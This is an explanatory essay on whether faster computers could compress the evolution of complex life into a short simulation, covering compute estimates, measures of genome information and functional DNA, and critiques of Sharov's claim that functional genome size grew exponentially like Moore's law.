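# Could faster computers compress the evolution of complex life into a short simulation?

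## What would it mean to run evolution faster on a computer?

Evolution is the change in a population's inherited traits from one generation to the next. On Earth, it took roughly four billion years to get from the first cells to today's animals. Programmers have run simplified versions of evolution since the 1950s, some to solve engineering problems and others to study evolution itself. These programs run through generations far faster than living things do, and computers have kept getting faster. Some writers have therefore suggested that a simulation could soon get from the first cells to today's animals in years or even days.

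An organism's genome is its hereditary instructions, stored in long molecules of DNA. Each letter of DNA is a base pair with four possible values, and the human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. A dividing bacterium passes on a copy of its whole genome, while a child of two parents gets half its DNA from each, so sex shuffles genetic variants into new combinations. Copying sometimes introduces errors called mutations, which may swap a single letter or duplicate, delete or reverse a long stretch. Many mutations do harm or make no difference, but a few help their carriers survive and reproduce. Those carriers leave more offspring, so the helpful variants become more common, a process called natural selection. A generation, the step from parent to offspring, takes minutes in some bacteria and about 20 years in humans.

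A program can copy this scheme without DNA. The computer scientist John Holland proposed a method for doing this, called a genetic algorithm, in the 1970s. The computer keeps a population of candidate solutions to a problem, scores each one, and fills the next generation with altered and recombined copies of the high scorers. The scoring step is called fitness evaluation, which means finding out how well one organism or program survives and reproduces.

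The unit of computing work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs per second. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, though people also use the name loosely for any steady exponential growth in computing. Doubling every two years gives a factor of 32 in a decade and about a million in forty years.

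### The optimistic argument

Livnat and Papadimitriou (2016), in *Sex as an Algorithm*, estimate that there have been about 10^12, or one trillion, generations since life began. Over 3.5 billion years, that averages a little more than a day per generation, which is plausible because most of our ancestors were microbes. A trillion is not a large number in computing, since a phone's processor takes more steps than that in an hour.

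Livnat and Papadimitriou marvelled at natural selection as an algorithm but made no forecast about simulating it. In an earlier set of slides, Papadimitriou (2014) quoted a related puzzle from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, who asked how anything could find a string 3 billion letters long in 3 billion years. An optimist might argue that if a blind process found the string in so few steps, a fast machine should be able to find something similar.

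Storage looks easy as well. At two bits per base pair, the human genome fills about 750 megabytes, which is a small corner of an ordinary disk. And the machines improve. Yampolskiy (2018), in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software*, collects statements by researchers who expected Moore's law to carry evolutionary methods forward. One of them calculates that if computing capacity doubles every 18 months, a run that takes 80 hours today will take 48 minutes in ten years. Yampolskiy also states the larger hope: if a computer can produce offspring in milliseconds and test them quickly, a process of several billion years might shrink to a few years on a supercomputer. (He goes on to argue that the resources required are far out of reach.)

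The speed of current hardware also supports the optimistic view. *Trust, but Verify* (Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation on a single very large chip with about 880,000 processors. It held 226.1 million evolving agents and ran at about 8,750 generations per second. The agents are dummies built to test a way of recording ancestry, and they do almost nothing that an organism does. Still, at that pace a laboratory could run a trillion generations, one after another, in roughly 3.6 years.

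### The argument from evolutionary algorithms

The formal version of the argument concerns intelligence and has roots in Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it. Turing compared the search for a good child machine to evolution. The machine's structure would correspond to hereditary material, changes to it would correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment would replace natural selection. Turing called survival of the fittest "a slow method for measuring advantages" and expected an intelligent experimenter to do better, partly because they would not have to wait for random mutations.

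Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, added the argument that if nature has evolved a thing, designing an equally good one cannot be impossibly difficult. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it, which Moravec thought they did once they had enough power for the weight: "With enough power anything will fly." Moravec estimated that the computers of the day were up to a million times too slow to match human nervous systems. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a reply to a related paper, apparently by the AI pioneer John McCarthy, argued that even a billion times more processing power might not be enough with the ideas then available.

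Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reduced the case to two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution could do it, people can do it before long. He defined "before long" as "within centuries" and listed artificial evolution as one of several possible routes. He also distrusted forecasts based on hardware trends because he thought the bottleneck was finding the right algorithms. Moravec and Chalmers both used evolution as proof that the problem has a solution, so neither needed anyone to rerun it.

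Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, pulled the two ideas apart. One version infers from our existence that engineers will probably find some way to build intelligence. The other, which they call the argument from evolutionary algorithms, says that computers will do it by evolving it:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes to produce.
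3. Before long, computers running genetic algorithms will be fast enough to recreate, within a human timescale, all the optimisation that natural selection carried out in our past.
4. Therefore genetic algorithms will before long match some of evolution's results, including human-level intelligence.

Evidence from biology is enough to establish the first premise, but the second is harder to establish than it looks. Shulman and Bostrom use "non-hard" to mean, roughly, that a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, so that brains like ours would evolve on most planets with life. Our own existence is weak evidence about the odds, because any beings who ask how likely intelligence is to evolve will find that evolution produced them, even if it succeeds on only one planet in a vast number.

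Premise 3 introduces computing power, and it is vaguer than the others because "optimisation" has no standard unit. Shulman and Bostrom instead counted the neurons a computer would have to simulate to test each creature's fitness. On that basis, they judged that a straightforward simulation would be out of reach even after another century of Moore's law, unless cleverer search reduced the computation needed by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

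### Three different goals

"Simulating evolution" can mean at least three projects, and the optimistic argument draws on all of them without keeping them apart.

Running evolution faster could mean repeating Earth's actual history to get trilobites, then dinosaurs, then us. This would require a record of the starting conditions, which nobody has, and a faithful copy of every later accident. Moreno and colleagues note that even inside a computer, repeating an individual outcome depends on reproducing the computation bit for bit, because evolution is so sensitive to single events. Researchers do rerun digital populations from saved points to find out when a later outcome became likely. *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments* (2026) explains that replaying a single population takes many additional runs from different moments, and that the method is probably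 intractable for systems that already need a lot of computation to run once. There are no saved populations for the early Earth, so the most one could attempt is a run from a broadly similar start, which would give no reason to expect the same animals.

A looser project is to evolve anything of comparable complexity in an artificial medium. The programmer can then choose physics that takes less computation and leave out DNA. The evolution must be open-ended, meaning that it keeps producing new and more complex forms. Tensen, Regan and colleagues (2026) write in *Microcosmos* that most simulators of artificial life either are abstract worlds with little connection to physical reality or have realistic physics but cannot handle the large populations that open-ended evolution requires. Their own engine models creatures as elastic filaments in a two-dimensional fluid, and search methods running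 on it have found many ways of swimming and of following chemical signals. This is a useful advance in simulation, but it is still far from producing an animal. Evolving comparable complexity also requires an agreed measure of it, or nobody could tell when the project had succeeded.

The narrowest project is to evolve one product, such as intelligence, which may not require simulating much of evolution. As Shulman and Bostrom observe, computers run on electricity, so a simulation doesn't have to re-evolve the molecules that supply cells with energy, although molecular evolution may account for a large share of all past selection. Nervous systems are less than a billion years old, and much of the selection since they appeared has acted on other things, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems. Leaving these parts out would reduce the computation needed to evolve intelligence,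 but it wouldn't help someone who wants to watch cells become animals, because the omitted parts include what that person wants to see.

The figures of a trillion generations and 3 billion letters describe Earth's history, but only the other two projects can simplify the organisms and their world. Anyone who applies those figures to a simplified simulation has to show that the same number of generations would still be enough, or still be necessary, under the changed conditions.

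### Matching a rate and finishing a total

Forecasts that computers will "match evolution" by some date are also ambiguous. They could mean that a computer will work as fast as the biosphere (all living things together), or that it will do in a short time all the work the biosphere has done since life began. A computer that only matched the biosphere's rate would need billions of years to do all that work.

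Yampolskiy quotes a calculation by Mahoney whose answer depends on this difference. Mahoney puts the total at about 10^50 operations over 3 billion years and the worldwide computing rate at about 10^20 operations per second, and estimates that if computing power grows tenfold every five years, it will be sufficient by about 2080. But 10^50 operations spread over 3 billion years come to about 10^33 per second. That is 10^13 times the worldwide rate, which would take 65 years to reach at Mahoney's pace of growth. So 2080 is roughly when the world's computers would be working as fast as the biosphere does. A simulation begun then, with no further gain in speed, would take 3 billion years. Finishing in one year would require computers 3 billion times faster still, or about 47 more years of the same growth, if it lasted.

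### What a run costs

The total work of a simulated evolution is a product of four numbers:

**total work = generations × population × cost of one fitness evaluation × number of runs**

*Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026) gives a small example. The experiment fills a grid of 512 × 1024 places with random programs, each 32 bytes long, and lets them mutate and interact for up to a million rounds, which we can treat as generations. A program can execute at most 512 instructions at a time, and most conditions have 100 separate runs. If every program used its full allowance once per round, 100 runs of a million rounds would execute about 2.7 × 10^16 instructions.

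The phone comparison uses only the first factor. It compares a trillion generations with a trillion processor steps, as if a processor could simulate a whole generation of every living thing in one step.

Of the four factors, the computation needed to evaluate fitness varies most between experiments. In an earlier study on the same family of chips, *Trackable Agent-based Evolution Models at Wafer Scale*, Moreno, Yang and colleagues (2024) used agents whose genome contained a number for their fitness. Mutation nudged the number up or down, and evaluation consisted of reading it. At the other extreme, *InterEvolve* (2026) evolves programs that define the rewards for a simulated humanoid robot, and each candidate is tested in a physical simulation. Tuning one program takes 3 generations of 4 candidates in 16 scenarios, or 192 episodes of 700 control steps each. In each round of the search, the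 language model that revises the programs takes one or two minutes, and simulation takes 16 to 34. Evolving something with a brain would presumably take far more computation, because the evaluation might have to include the brain's growth and learning.

The factors also differ in how they affect waiting time. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) describes evolution as a repeated cycle of generating and testing candidates, in which each new population is the source of the next. Generations must therefore run one after another. Separate processors can simulate the members of a population in parallel, and they can do the same for separate runs. With enough processors, population size no longer affects the waiting time, though simulating a larger population still takes more computation and costs more money.

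This puts a limit on speed that extra processors cannot remove. A simulation that fits a trillion generations into a year has about 32 microseconds for each one. One that fits them into a day has 86 nanoseconds, a few hundred clock cycles on an ordinary processor, in which an organism must develop, live and reproduce. If a generation took one second, the trillion would last about 32,000 years, however large the computer. Letting different parts of the population run at their own pace reduces waiting, but a child still cannot exist before its parent does. The way around this limit would be to need fewer generations, which is possible, because the trillion describes what happened on Earth and nobody has shown that it is a minimum.

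An experimenter also can't freely shrink the population to get more generations. Moreno and colleagues compare Avida, a system of self-copying programs, with the *E. coli* bacteria in a long-running laboratory experiment. On a single processor, Avida runs about 20,000 generations a day with a population of 10,000. The bacteria go through about six a day, with an effective population of 30 million per flask. Avida's generations pass thousands of times faster, but both systems produce roughly 200 million births a day. Rare innovations and the move from single cells to many-celled bodies are also less likely to appear in a small population, so a run that gains speed by shrinking the population may lose the events it was meant to reach.

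The number of runs is the easiest factor to overlook, because our one example, Earth, succeeded. If a run succeeds with probability *p*, an experimenter will need 1/*p* runs on average, so a one-in-a-thousand chance multiplies the expected amount of computation by 1,000. Runs can fail. In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), where each organism develops by training a model and a population has only 100 members, a mutant that had destroyed its own genes took 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17. Its offspring could not replicate, and the population died out in generation 18.

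## How much information does a genome hold, and does it measure complexity?

Part of the case for a cheap simulation is that genomes take up so little storage. Two binary digits are enough to tell four letters apart, so a base pair holds at most two bits. The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* has about 4.6 million base pairs, which gives its genome a capacity of 9.2 million bits, or about 1.2 megabytes. The human genome, at a more exact 3.1 billion base pairs, comes to about 775. (This counts one set of chromosomes. We inherit a second set from the other parent, but the two are so alike that the second adds little.)

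These figures are storage capacities. A disk has the same capacity whether it holds an encyclopedia or random noise, and a genome's length likewise doesn't show how much of the genome does anything.

### The C-value paradox

Genome length does not measure complexity, since the longest known genome belongs to a small fern from New Caledonia, *Tmesipteris oblanceolata*. Fernández, Amice and colleagues (2024), in *A 160 Gbp fork fern genome shatters size record for eukaryotes*, stained the fern's cell nuclei with a fluorescent dye and compared their brightness with that of nuclei from plants of known genome size. They found that the fern has about 160 billion base pairs, more than 50 times as many as humans. Among animals, lungfish have the largest known genomes. Schartl, Woltering and colleagues (2024), in *The genomes of all lungfish inform on genome expansion and tetrapod evolution*, sequenced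 a South American species with about 91 billion base pairs.

| Organism | Base pairs | Capacity at two bits each |
|---|---|---|
| *Encephalitozoon intestinalis*, a single-celled parasite | 2.6 million | 0.65 megabytes |
| *E. coli* | 4.6 million | 1.2 megabytes |
| Thale cress, a small weed | 135 million | 34 megabytes |
| Human | 3.1 billion | 775 megabytes |
| South American lungfish | 91 billion | 23 gigabytes |
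| *Tmesipteris oblanceolata* | 160 billion | 40 gigabytes |

The amount of DNA in an organism's genome corresponds poorly to its complexity. Biologists call this the C-value paradox, after the C-value, the amount of DNA in a sperm or egg nucleus. Among eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, the largest known genome is over 61,000 times the size of the smallest.

This is mostly because genomes grow by copying what they already contain. Schartl and colleagues found 19,777 protein-coding genes in the South American lungfish, slightly fewer than the 20,687 that *An Integrated Encyclopedia of DNA Elements in the Human Genome* (ENCODE Project Consortium, 2012) lists for humans. About 85 billion of the lungfish's 91 billion base pairs are transposable elements, stretches of DNA that can insert copies of themselves elsewhere in the genome. Over the past 100 million years, its genome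 has grown by more than the length of the human genome every 10 million years, while its ancestors lost nearly all their scales and their limb-like fins shrank to threads. In the fern, repeated doubling of whole sets of chromosomes probably helped repeats accumulate.

This growth need not have been useful. *Relaxation of Natural Selection in the Evolution of the Giant Lungfish Genomes* (2023) found signs of weakened selection on lungfish genes and proposed that the genomes grew because selection was too weak to prevent it. Salamanders with larger genomes even tend to have simpler nervous systems. *Hellbender Genome Sequences Shed Light on Genomic Expansion* (2014) attributed this to larger cells, which come with more DNA and divide and specialise more slowly.

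### How much human DNA is functional?

A better measure would count only the functional genome, the part of an organism's DNA whose sequence affects survival or reproduction. Estimates of the functional share of the human genome have ranged from about 3% to 80%, largely because researchers meant different things by "functional".

The 80% comes from ENCODE, a large project to catalogue the working parts of human DNA. Its researchers looked for biochemical activity in 147 types of cell, such as proteins attaching to a stretch of DNA or the cell transcribing it (copying it into RNA, the first step in using a gene). They found at least one such event, in at least one cell type, across 80.4% of the genome. This is a loose test, since a stretch would count even if the cell transcribed it by accident and discarded the RNA. The parts of genes that specify proteins cover only 1.22% of the genome.

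Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014) objected in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* that ENCODE's definition makes the answer depend on which experiments people run and where they set the statistical cutoff. They looked for the effects of selection instead. When researchers line up the genomes of two mammals, they find places where one species has gained or lost letters. In DNA that does nothing, these changes fall more or less at random, so the distances between them follow a predictable pattern. Real genomes contain more long stretches without such changes than this pattern predicts, presumably because animals with changes there left fewer descendants. From the size of this excess, they estimated that selection currently preserves 8.2% of the human genome, with a range of 7.1% to 9.2%, or 220 to 286 million base pairs.

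Later studies have changed the figure only slightly. Christmas, Kaplow and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary constraint and innovation across hundreds of placental mammals*, compared 240 species and put the minimum at 332 million base pairs, or 10.7% of the human genome. They could confidently identify only 101 million of the individual letters, so the total is known better than which letters it includes. Di, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans*, used genetic differences among living people, where harmful variants tend to stay rare. They estimated that 9.0% to 9.2% of mutations outside the protein-coding parts are harmful, or 7.7% after correcting for a likely bias. Comparisons between species can miss DNA that became useful only recently. Studies of living people avoid that problem, so the similarity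 of the two results is reassuring.

*The Vertebrate Genomes Project Phase I* (2026) reports much higher figures. Software predicted that regulatory elements, which control when and where genes are active, cover 33.5% to 68.2% of each vertebrate genome examined. Even if these elements are real, most of their letters may not matter. Di and colleagues found that about 91% of mutations in active enhancers, a common type of regulatory element, are neutral.

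Critics of ENCODE had suggested that much of the human genome's transcription is background noise, which any long stretch of DNA would produce. To test this, Adey, Maddock and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Transcription in the Human Genome Exceeds Background Noise*, used a deep-learning model to predict where transcription would start in reversed and shuffled versions of the genome. The reversed genome had about 23% as many predicted starting points as the real one, and the most thorough shuffle left 101 of the more than 2 million predicted in the real genome. If the model can be trusted on sequences so unlike its training data, noise explains only a minority of transcription. The rest isn't necessarily functional, because Adey and colleagues think it could result from either selection or a bias in the way mutations arise. They give no new estimate of the functional percentage.

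The low estimates may also miss DNA whose length matters but whose letters don't. *High Rate of Mutation and Efficient Removal by Selection of Structural Variants* (2026), a study of the worm *C. elegans*, points out that a spacer between a gene and its enhancer might tolerate any letters but not a change of length. Methods that count only swapped letters would miss such a spacer, although Rands and colleagues counted insertions and deletions too and still got 8.2%. Even so, the spacer would hold very little information, because specifying a length of around 1,000 letters takes about 10 bits, while specifying the letters themselves would take 2,000.

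The definition based on selection is the right one for a question about repeating evolution's work, because only DNA whose sequence matters required selection to produce or maintain it. At two bits per base pair, 8.2% of the human genome comes to about 64 megabytes, and the 10.7% estimate comes to about 83. This helps the optimist's case, because it shortens the string that evolution had to find in Valiant's puzzle to roughly a tenth of its length.

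### Length, shortest description and physical complexity

Even 64 megabytes is an upper limit, because many functional sites work equally well with two or three different letters. Counting base pairs also doesn't account for repetition. A lungfish genome full of copies should need fewer bits than its length suggests. One way to measure this is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given sequence. A million repeats of the same letter have a very low Kolmogorov complexity, because a one-line program can print them.

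The trouble is that random sequences score highest, because there is no pattern for a short program to exploit. When a transposable element stops doing anything, mutations gradually scramble its copies, and the shortest description of the genome gets longer as the junk decays. Kolmogorov complexity also takes no account of whether a sequence works. A program that prints the human genome backwards needs only one extra instruction, so the forward and backward versions score almost the same. Adey and colleagues describe an experiment in which other researchers put a reversed 100,000-letter stretch of human DNA into mouse cells. The cells transcribed the forward version but essentially none of the reversed one. (There is a practical difficulty too. No general procedure can find the shortest program, so compression software gives only an upper limit.)

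Adami, Ofria and Collier (2000), in *Evolution of Biological Complexity*, proposed a measure that deals with both problems. Physical complexity is the information a genome holds about its environment, and they estimate it from how far selection has restricted the sequence across a population:

**C = L − Σ H(i)**

Here *L* is the number of sites in the genome, and *H(i)* is the variability, or entropy, at site *i*. If *p* is the share of the population with a particular letter at that site, then *H(i)* = −Σ *p* log *p*, summed over the four letters. With logarithms to base 4, *H(i)* is 0 when the whole population has the same letter and 1 when all four are equally common. Multiplying *C* by two converts it to bits.

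Suppose a population has genomes of ten letters. At six sites every member has the same letter, because any change there is fatal. At the other four, all four letters are equally common. Then

C = 10 − (6 × 0 + 4 × 1) = 6

which is 12 bits of information in a genome with a capacity of 20. If one of the six sites worked equally well with either of two letters, its entropy would be one half and *C* would fall to 5.5. Someone with a single genome from this population would see ten letters and have no way to tell which ones mattered.

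The formula is an approximation, as Adami and colleagues acknowledge, because it treats every site separately. If two sites can hold any letter as long as they match, each looks random on its own, so the formula assigns the pair no information. The pair actually holds one unit, because the first site completely determines the second.

The population also needs time to vary. After a helpful mutation spreads, everyone briefly shares the useless DNA that came with it, so the useless sites look fixed. A similar problem occurs on a larger scale in humans, who share such recent ancestors that most letters, including those in junk DNA, are the same in nearly everybody. A naive calculation would therefore count almost the whole genome as information. Comparing different species avoids this because their useless sites have had tens of millions of years to drift apart.

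The information in a genome is always about a particular environment. *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium that causes lung disease, has a physical complexity of a little under a million base pairs in the airways where it lives. Adami and colleagues put its complexity close to zero almost everywhere else, because the bacterium can't survive there.

Adami and colleagues, who tracked physical complexity in populations of self-copying programs, state that they assume an organism's complexity reflects that of its genome. The available numbers don't settle whether it does. Christmas and colleagues found that at least 239 million base pairs are under selection in mice, 332 million in humans and 359 million in chimpanzees, but they can't tell whether the differences are real or come from the choice of species and the quality of the data. Physical complexity is still a much better measure than genome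 length, since it wouldn't rank a fern above humans for having more repeated DNA. But it only measures what selection has preserved in the DNA, and two animals with similar amounts might use it to build very different bodies.

### Storing a genome and finding one

If the functional part of a human genome fits into 64 megabytes, that is the storage needed for the result of evolution. The computation needed to find that result is a separate quantity, and the genome's size doesn't set any of the four factors that determine the total work of a simulation.

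The ten-letter example shows how much the number of tries needed to find the same 12 bits can vary. Six letters have to be right, and there are 4^6, or 4,096, ways to fill six sites. If an organism gets no benefit until all six are correct, an experimenter drawing random sequences will need 4,096 tries on average. If each correct letter helps a little, the experimenter can work on one site at a time and will need at most 18 changes, three at each site. With 60 required letters instead of six, the second method needs at most 180 changes, while the first needs about 10^36 tries.

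Natural selection lies somewhere between these extremes, and we can't tell from genome size where it lies or how much computation an attempt takes. A computer can check a six-letter string against a known answer almost instantly, but in nature the test of a genome is whether the organism survives and reproduces. Even the 32-byte programs in the digital primordial soup could take tens of quadrillions of instructions to evolve.

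### Is a genome like a software file?

People persuaded by the storage argument often think of the genome as a program. The forum essay *Information theory and FOOM* ("foom" is slang for sudden, runaway growth in machine intelligence) treats the information in DNA as the input and an organism's ability to solve problems as the output. It estimates that 51% of the information in human DNA would build a bacterium at best, while 95% to 99% could build a chimpanzee, and concludes that a little extra information can produce a lot of extra intelligence.

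The essay depends on a doubtful way of counting that places almost all of a genome's information in the sequences of protein building blocks, most of which are about two billion years old. Christmas and colleagues found that 80% of the individual letters they could identify as under selection lie outside the protein-coding parts. One commenter objected that cutting up and rearranging a program's machine code keeps the number of bits the same but probably destroys the function. File size therefore has the same weakness as genome length.

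The comparison is partly sound, because genomes and programs are both strings of discrete symbols that can be copied with very few errors, and one wrong symbol can be enough to ruin either. But the size of a program file leaves out the processor, the operating system and any shared code that the program uses. We rarely notice this because we already have the computer. The size of a genome likewise leaves out the living cell that runs it, which a simulation would have to provide.

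Much of what builds an organism isn't written in its DNA. A gene gives the order of the amino acids in a protein, and the forces between atoms then fold the chain into a working shape. In *Genome increase as a clock for the origin and evolution of life*, which fits a growth curve to the size of functional genomes, Sharov (2006) notes that DNA doesn't encode the structure of amino acids, sugars, steroids or even its own letters. Cells make and use these molecules through chemical reactions involving proteins that bind to them. An animal also has to develop from an egg that already contains working machinery, and in mammals it does so inside a womb. A simulation would have to calculate each part of this physical process that matters, or replace it with something simpler, every time it tested an organism.

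File size doesn't limit running time either. A three-line program that counts to 10^40 would still be running on a fast computer long after the Sun had burned out.

The best defense of the comparison is that the genome's size matters because physics provides all this help. Physics already supplied protein folding and the chemistry of sugar, so selection only had to produce the instructions in the DNA, which for humans probably amount to less than 100 megabytes. If engineers could start with a suitable machine to run those instructions, the amount they would have to discover would be limited, and small by the standards of modern software.

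I think this is right as far as it goes, and it would be a mistake to dismiss the genome's size as meaningless.

However, the limit depends on the machine. The same DNA would be useless in a simulation with simplified chemistry, just as *Mycoplasma* genes are useless outside an airway. Organisms in that simulation would need different instructions, which might be shorter or longer.

The present genome also records only what selection has kept. Rands and colleagues estimate that functional noncoding DNA turns over with a half-life of about 130 million years, as old stretches lose their function and new ones gain it. Only 2.2% of the human genome has stayed under selection in both humans and mice since the two lines separated. If the same rate had held for the past 500 million years, our ancestors would have replaced the equivalent of all this noncoding DNA nearly three times over. A limit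 on what the genome specifies today therefore doesn't cap the total that selection had to specify along the way, and it leaves out all the variants that selection eliminated.

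## Has biological complexity grown exponentially, as computing has?

Estimating a rate of evolution requires genome sizes from several dates, but fossils of early life contain no DNA. Sharov therefore used living organisms as stand-ins for their ancestors. For each of five groups, he plotted the functional genome size of a living member against the date the group first appeared. The points fell close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means exponential growth, as in Moore's law.

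### Five points on a line

| Group | First appeared (years ago) | Genome used | Functional base pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prokaryotes (cells without a nucleus) | 3.5 billion | Smallest known | 500,000 |
| Eukaryotes | 1.8 to 2.3 billion | Smallest known | 2.9 million |
| Worms | 1 billion | 75% of *C. elegans* | 73 million |
| Fish | 500 million | A third of the fugu, a pufferfish | 133 million |
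| Mammals | About 125 million | 15% of mouse, rat and human | 480 million |

Sharov's estimate that 15% of the mammal genome is functional is a compromise. Only about 5% of the genome was known to be shared between mammal species, but some functional DNA may be unique to one species. Transposable elements that land in functional DNA tend to disappear because their carriers do worse. Long stretches without these elements are therefore probably functional. Such stretches cover 20% of the genome if the minimum length is 5,000 letters, and 12% if it is 10,000. The estimates in the previous section would roughly halve Sharov's figure, which is a small change on a scale that covers a thousandfold range.

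For the two oldest groups, Sharov chose the smallest genomes on record, because most modern microbes have presumably gained DNA since their groups began. The organisms with these genomes are parasites or live attached to other cells, and may have lost genes. Sharov accepted this because a smaller starting genome makes the line steeper, which gives a later and more cautious date for the origin of life.

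He left out plants, partly because their functional genomes grew more slowly and he wanted the curve to follow the groups whose functional genomes grew most. Even the largest known bacterial genome implies growth of only 2.5-fold per billion years, and the largest known genome among the archaea, the other main group of prokaryotes, implies 1.9-fold.

The fitted line is

**log₁₀(y) = 8.64 + 0.89x**

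where *y* is the functional genome in base pairs and *x* is time in billions of years, with the present at zero and the past negative. Each billion years adds 0.89 to the logarithm, which multiplies the genome by 10^0.89, or 7.8. Sharov then moved the two oldest points by up to 300 million years and up to a factor of two in size, and the growth rate ranged from 4.6-fold to 15.3-fold.

Sharov also gave reasons to expect exponential growth. A gene that makes copying more accurate protects every other gene, including ones that appear later. New genes usually start as copies of old ones, so a large genome supplies more raw material. A large genome also produces more kinds of cells and chemical pathways in which a new gene might be useful. These mechanisms are plausible, but none determines the growth rate or requires it to stay constant. Sharov wrote that the data were consistent with exponential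 growth but could not prove it.

### An origin before the Earth

If the line continues backwards, it reaches a single base pair at 8.64 ÷ 0.89, or 9.7 billion years ago, but the Earth is only about 4.5 billion years old. Sharov and Gordon (2013) gave the same date in *Life Before Earth*, plus or minus 2.5 billion years. They concluded that life took about 5 billion years to become as complex as bacteria and reached the young Earth as spores from elsewhere, an idea known as panspermia.

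They also put the doubling time at 376 million years, the figure people usually compare with Moore's law. The slope of the line implies a slightly shorter time, 338 million years. Both figures are well within the range from Sharov's sensitivity test, which works out to about 250 to 450 million years.

The journal had printed three reviews and Sharov's replies with his original paper. Eugene Koonin, an evolutionary biologist, objected that the plot combines prokaryotes and eukaryotes, whose complexity followed different trends. All life was prokaryotic for the first 1.5 to 2 billion years, yet the plot has only one point for prokaryotes, and Koonin knew of no evidence that their largest genomes grew in that time or since. He thought complexity had risen rapidly at first, levelled off, and risen again when eukaryotes appeared. Sharov answered that if prokaryotes had always grown in complexity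 more slowly, life must be even older. That follows only if growth was also slow before the first prokaryotes, which is the point in dispute.

Chris Adami, whose measure of complexity Sharov had adopted, called the paper "an example of how not to analyze data". He said that four of his own marathon times fitted a falling line very well, but that he would not use them to predict when he would run at the speed of sound. He also thought life could not have begun with a few letters of DNA, because there must have been a smallest workable genome, and its size would determine where the curve starts. Sharov responded by adding an argument that heredity began with single molecules and grew in small steps, because a complete cell was far too unlikely to assemble by chance.

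The third reviewer, Arcady Mushegian, argued that the relevant genome belonged to the last universal common ancestor, the organism from which all known life descends. Reconstructions at the time gave it 600 to 1,000 genes. Mushegian agreed that early life seemed to have had very little time to evolve that many, but said evolution might have been faster then. Sharov replied that he had used existing genomes and kept his estimates conservative.

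Later work strengthens this objection. Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues (2024), in *The nature of the last universal common ancestor*, dated the ancestor using genes that had duplicated before it lived, and estimated its genome size from the gene families it probably had. They concluded that it lived about 4.2 billion years ago and had about 2.75 million base pairs, much like a modern bacterium. Sharov's line predicts about 80,000 for that date. Refitting the line with this ancestor as the first point puts the origin of life about 15 billion years ago, before the Big Bang. Five points are too few to prove anything, but the result suggests that the growth rate changed, and even panspermia would not allow an origin that early.

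Marzban, Viswanathan and Yurtsever (2014), in *Earth before life*, accepted Sharov's five points and criticised the statistics. Errors in the dates make a fitted line too flat, and a flatter line takes longer to reach one base pair. The correction is to multiply the slope by

**λ = 1 + (dating error)² ÷ (spread of the true dates)²**

With a typical dating error of 500 million years and a spread of 1.36 billion years, λ is about 1.14. An error that large is plausible. For example, Sharov dated the first worms to a billion years ago, while a more recent compilation dates the first invertebrates to about 600 million years ago.

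The corrected line still reaches one base pair about 8.5 billion years ago, but its 95% prediction interval extends to 4.5 billion, so the five data points cannot determine whether life began on Earth or elsewhere. Yuri Wolf, one of the paper's reviewers, asked how much less likely the 4.5-billion-year date was than the 8.5-billion-year one, but the authors did not calculate this.

Pigliucci (2013), in *Moore's law and the origin of life*, placed Sharov and Gordon's paper "at the borderlands between science and pseudoscience". The specific objections are more useful than that label because they don't reject the whole paper. Adami was willing to accept that functional DNA has increased during evolution, and added that nobody should be terribly surprised by this.

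### Ten doublings in twenty years

Going from 500,000 base pairs to 480 million is a 960-fold increase, or about ten doublings. MIT Technology Review's *Moore's Law and the Origin of Life* (2013) described the two growth curves as identical except that life doubles every 376 million years and computing doubles every two years. Extending this comparison, ten doublings of computing would take twenty years, which might suggest that a computer could get from bacteria to mammals in that time.

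Equating the two curves is a mistake because Moore's law describes doublings of a resource, the number of transistors on a chip, while Sharov's curve describes doublings of an outcome, the amount of functional DNA in the most successful lineages. To convert one into the other, you would have to know how much more computation it takes to evolve a genome twice as large, which Sharov's curve doesn't show.

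The answer depends heavily on this missing number:

| Extra work each time the genome doubles | Computing doublings needed for ten genome doublings | Time at two years each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10 | 20 years |
| 4 times | 20 | 40 years |
| 10 times | 33 | 66 years |

The twenty-year answer assumes the first row, but the true answer could be much worse than even the last row's. In the previous section's all-or-nothing search, each extra letter multiplies the number of tries by four. Each doubling of computing power would then add half a letter to the genome, and twenty years of Moore's law would add five letters.

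Every row also assumes that the computer can already evolve something like a bacterium in an acceptable time at the start. The curve provides no evidence for this assumption, because its first point is a bacterium that has already evolved.

The history of life doesn't support a one-to-one exchange between computing power and complexity either. The nearest natural equivalent of computing power is the number of organisms that selection has to work with. Sharov cites a finding by Michael Lynch and John Conery that species with larger genomes tend to have smaller effective populations (the effective population is the size of an idealised population in which chance would matter as much as it does in the real one). Mammals also breed far more slowly than bacteria. The lineage that led to us probably had fewer births per year as its genome kept doubling, so complexity can grow even while selection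 has fewer organisms to work with.

Growth rates also differ within technology. In the best-known comparison between evolution and Moore's law, Sharov and Gordon report that the number of scientific publications doubled every 15 years between 1900 and 1960 and that patents double about every 25 years, while computing and similar technologies have doubled in about one year. They use this gap to argue against predicting a "technological singularity" from computer speed alone.

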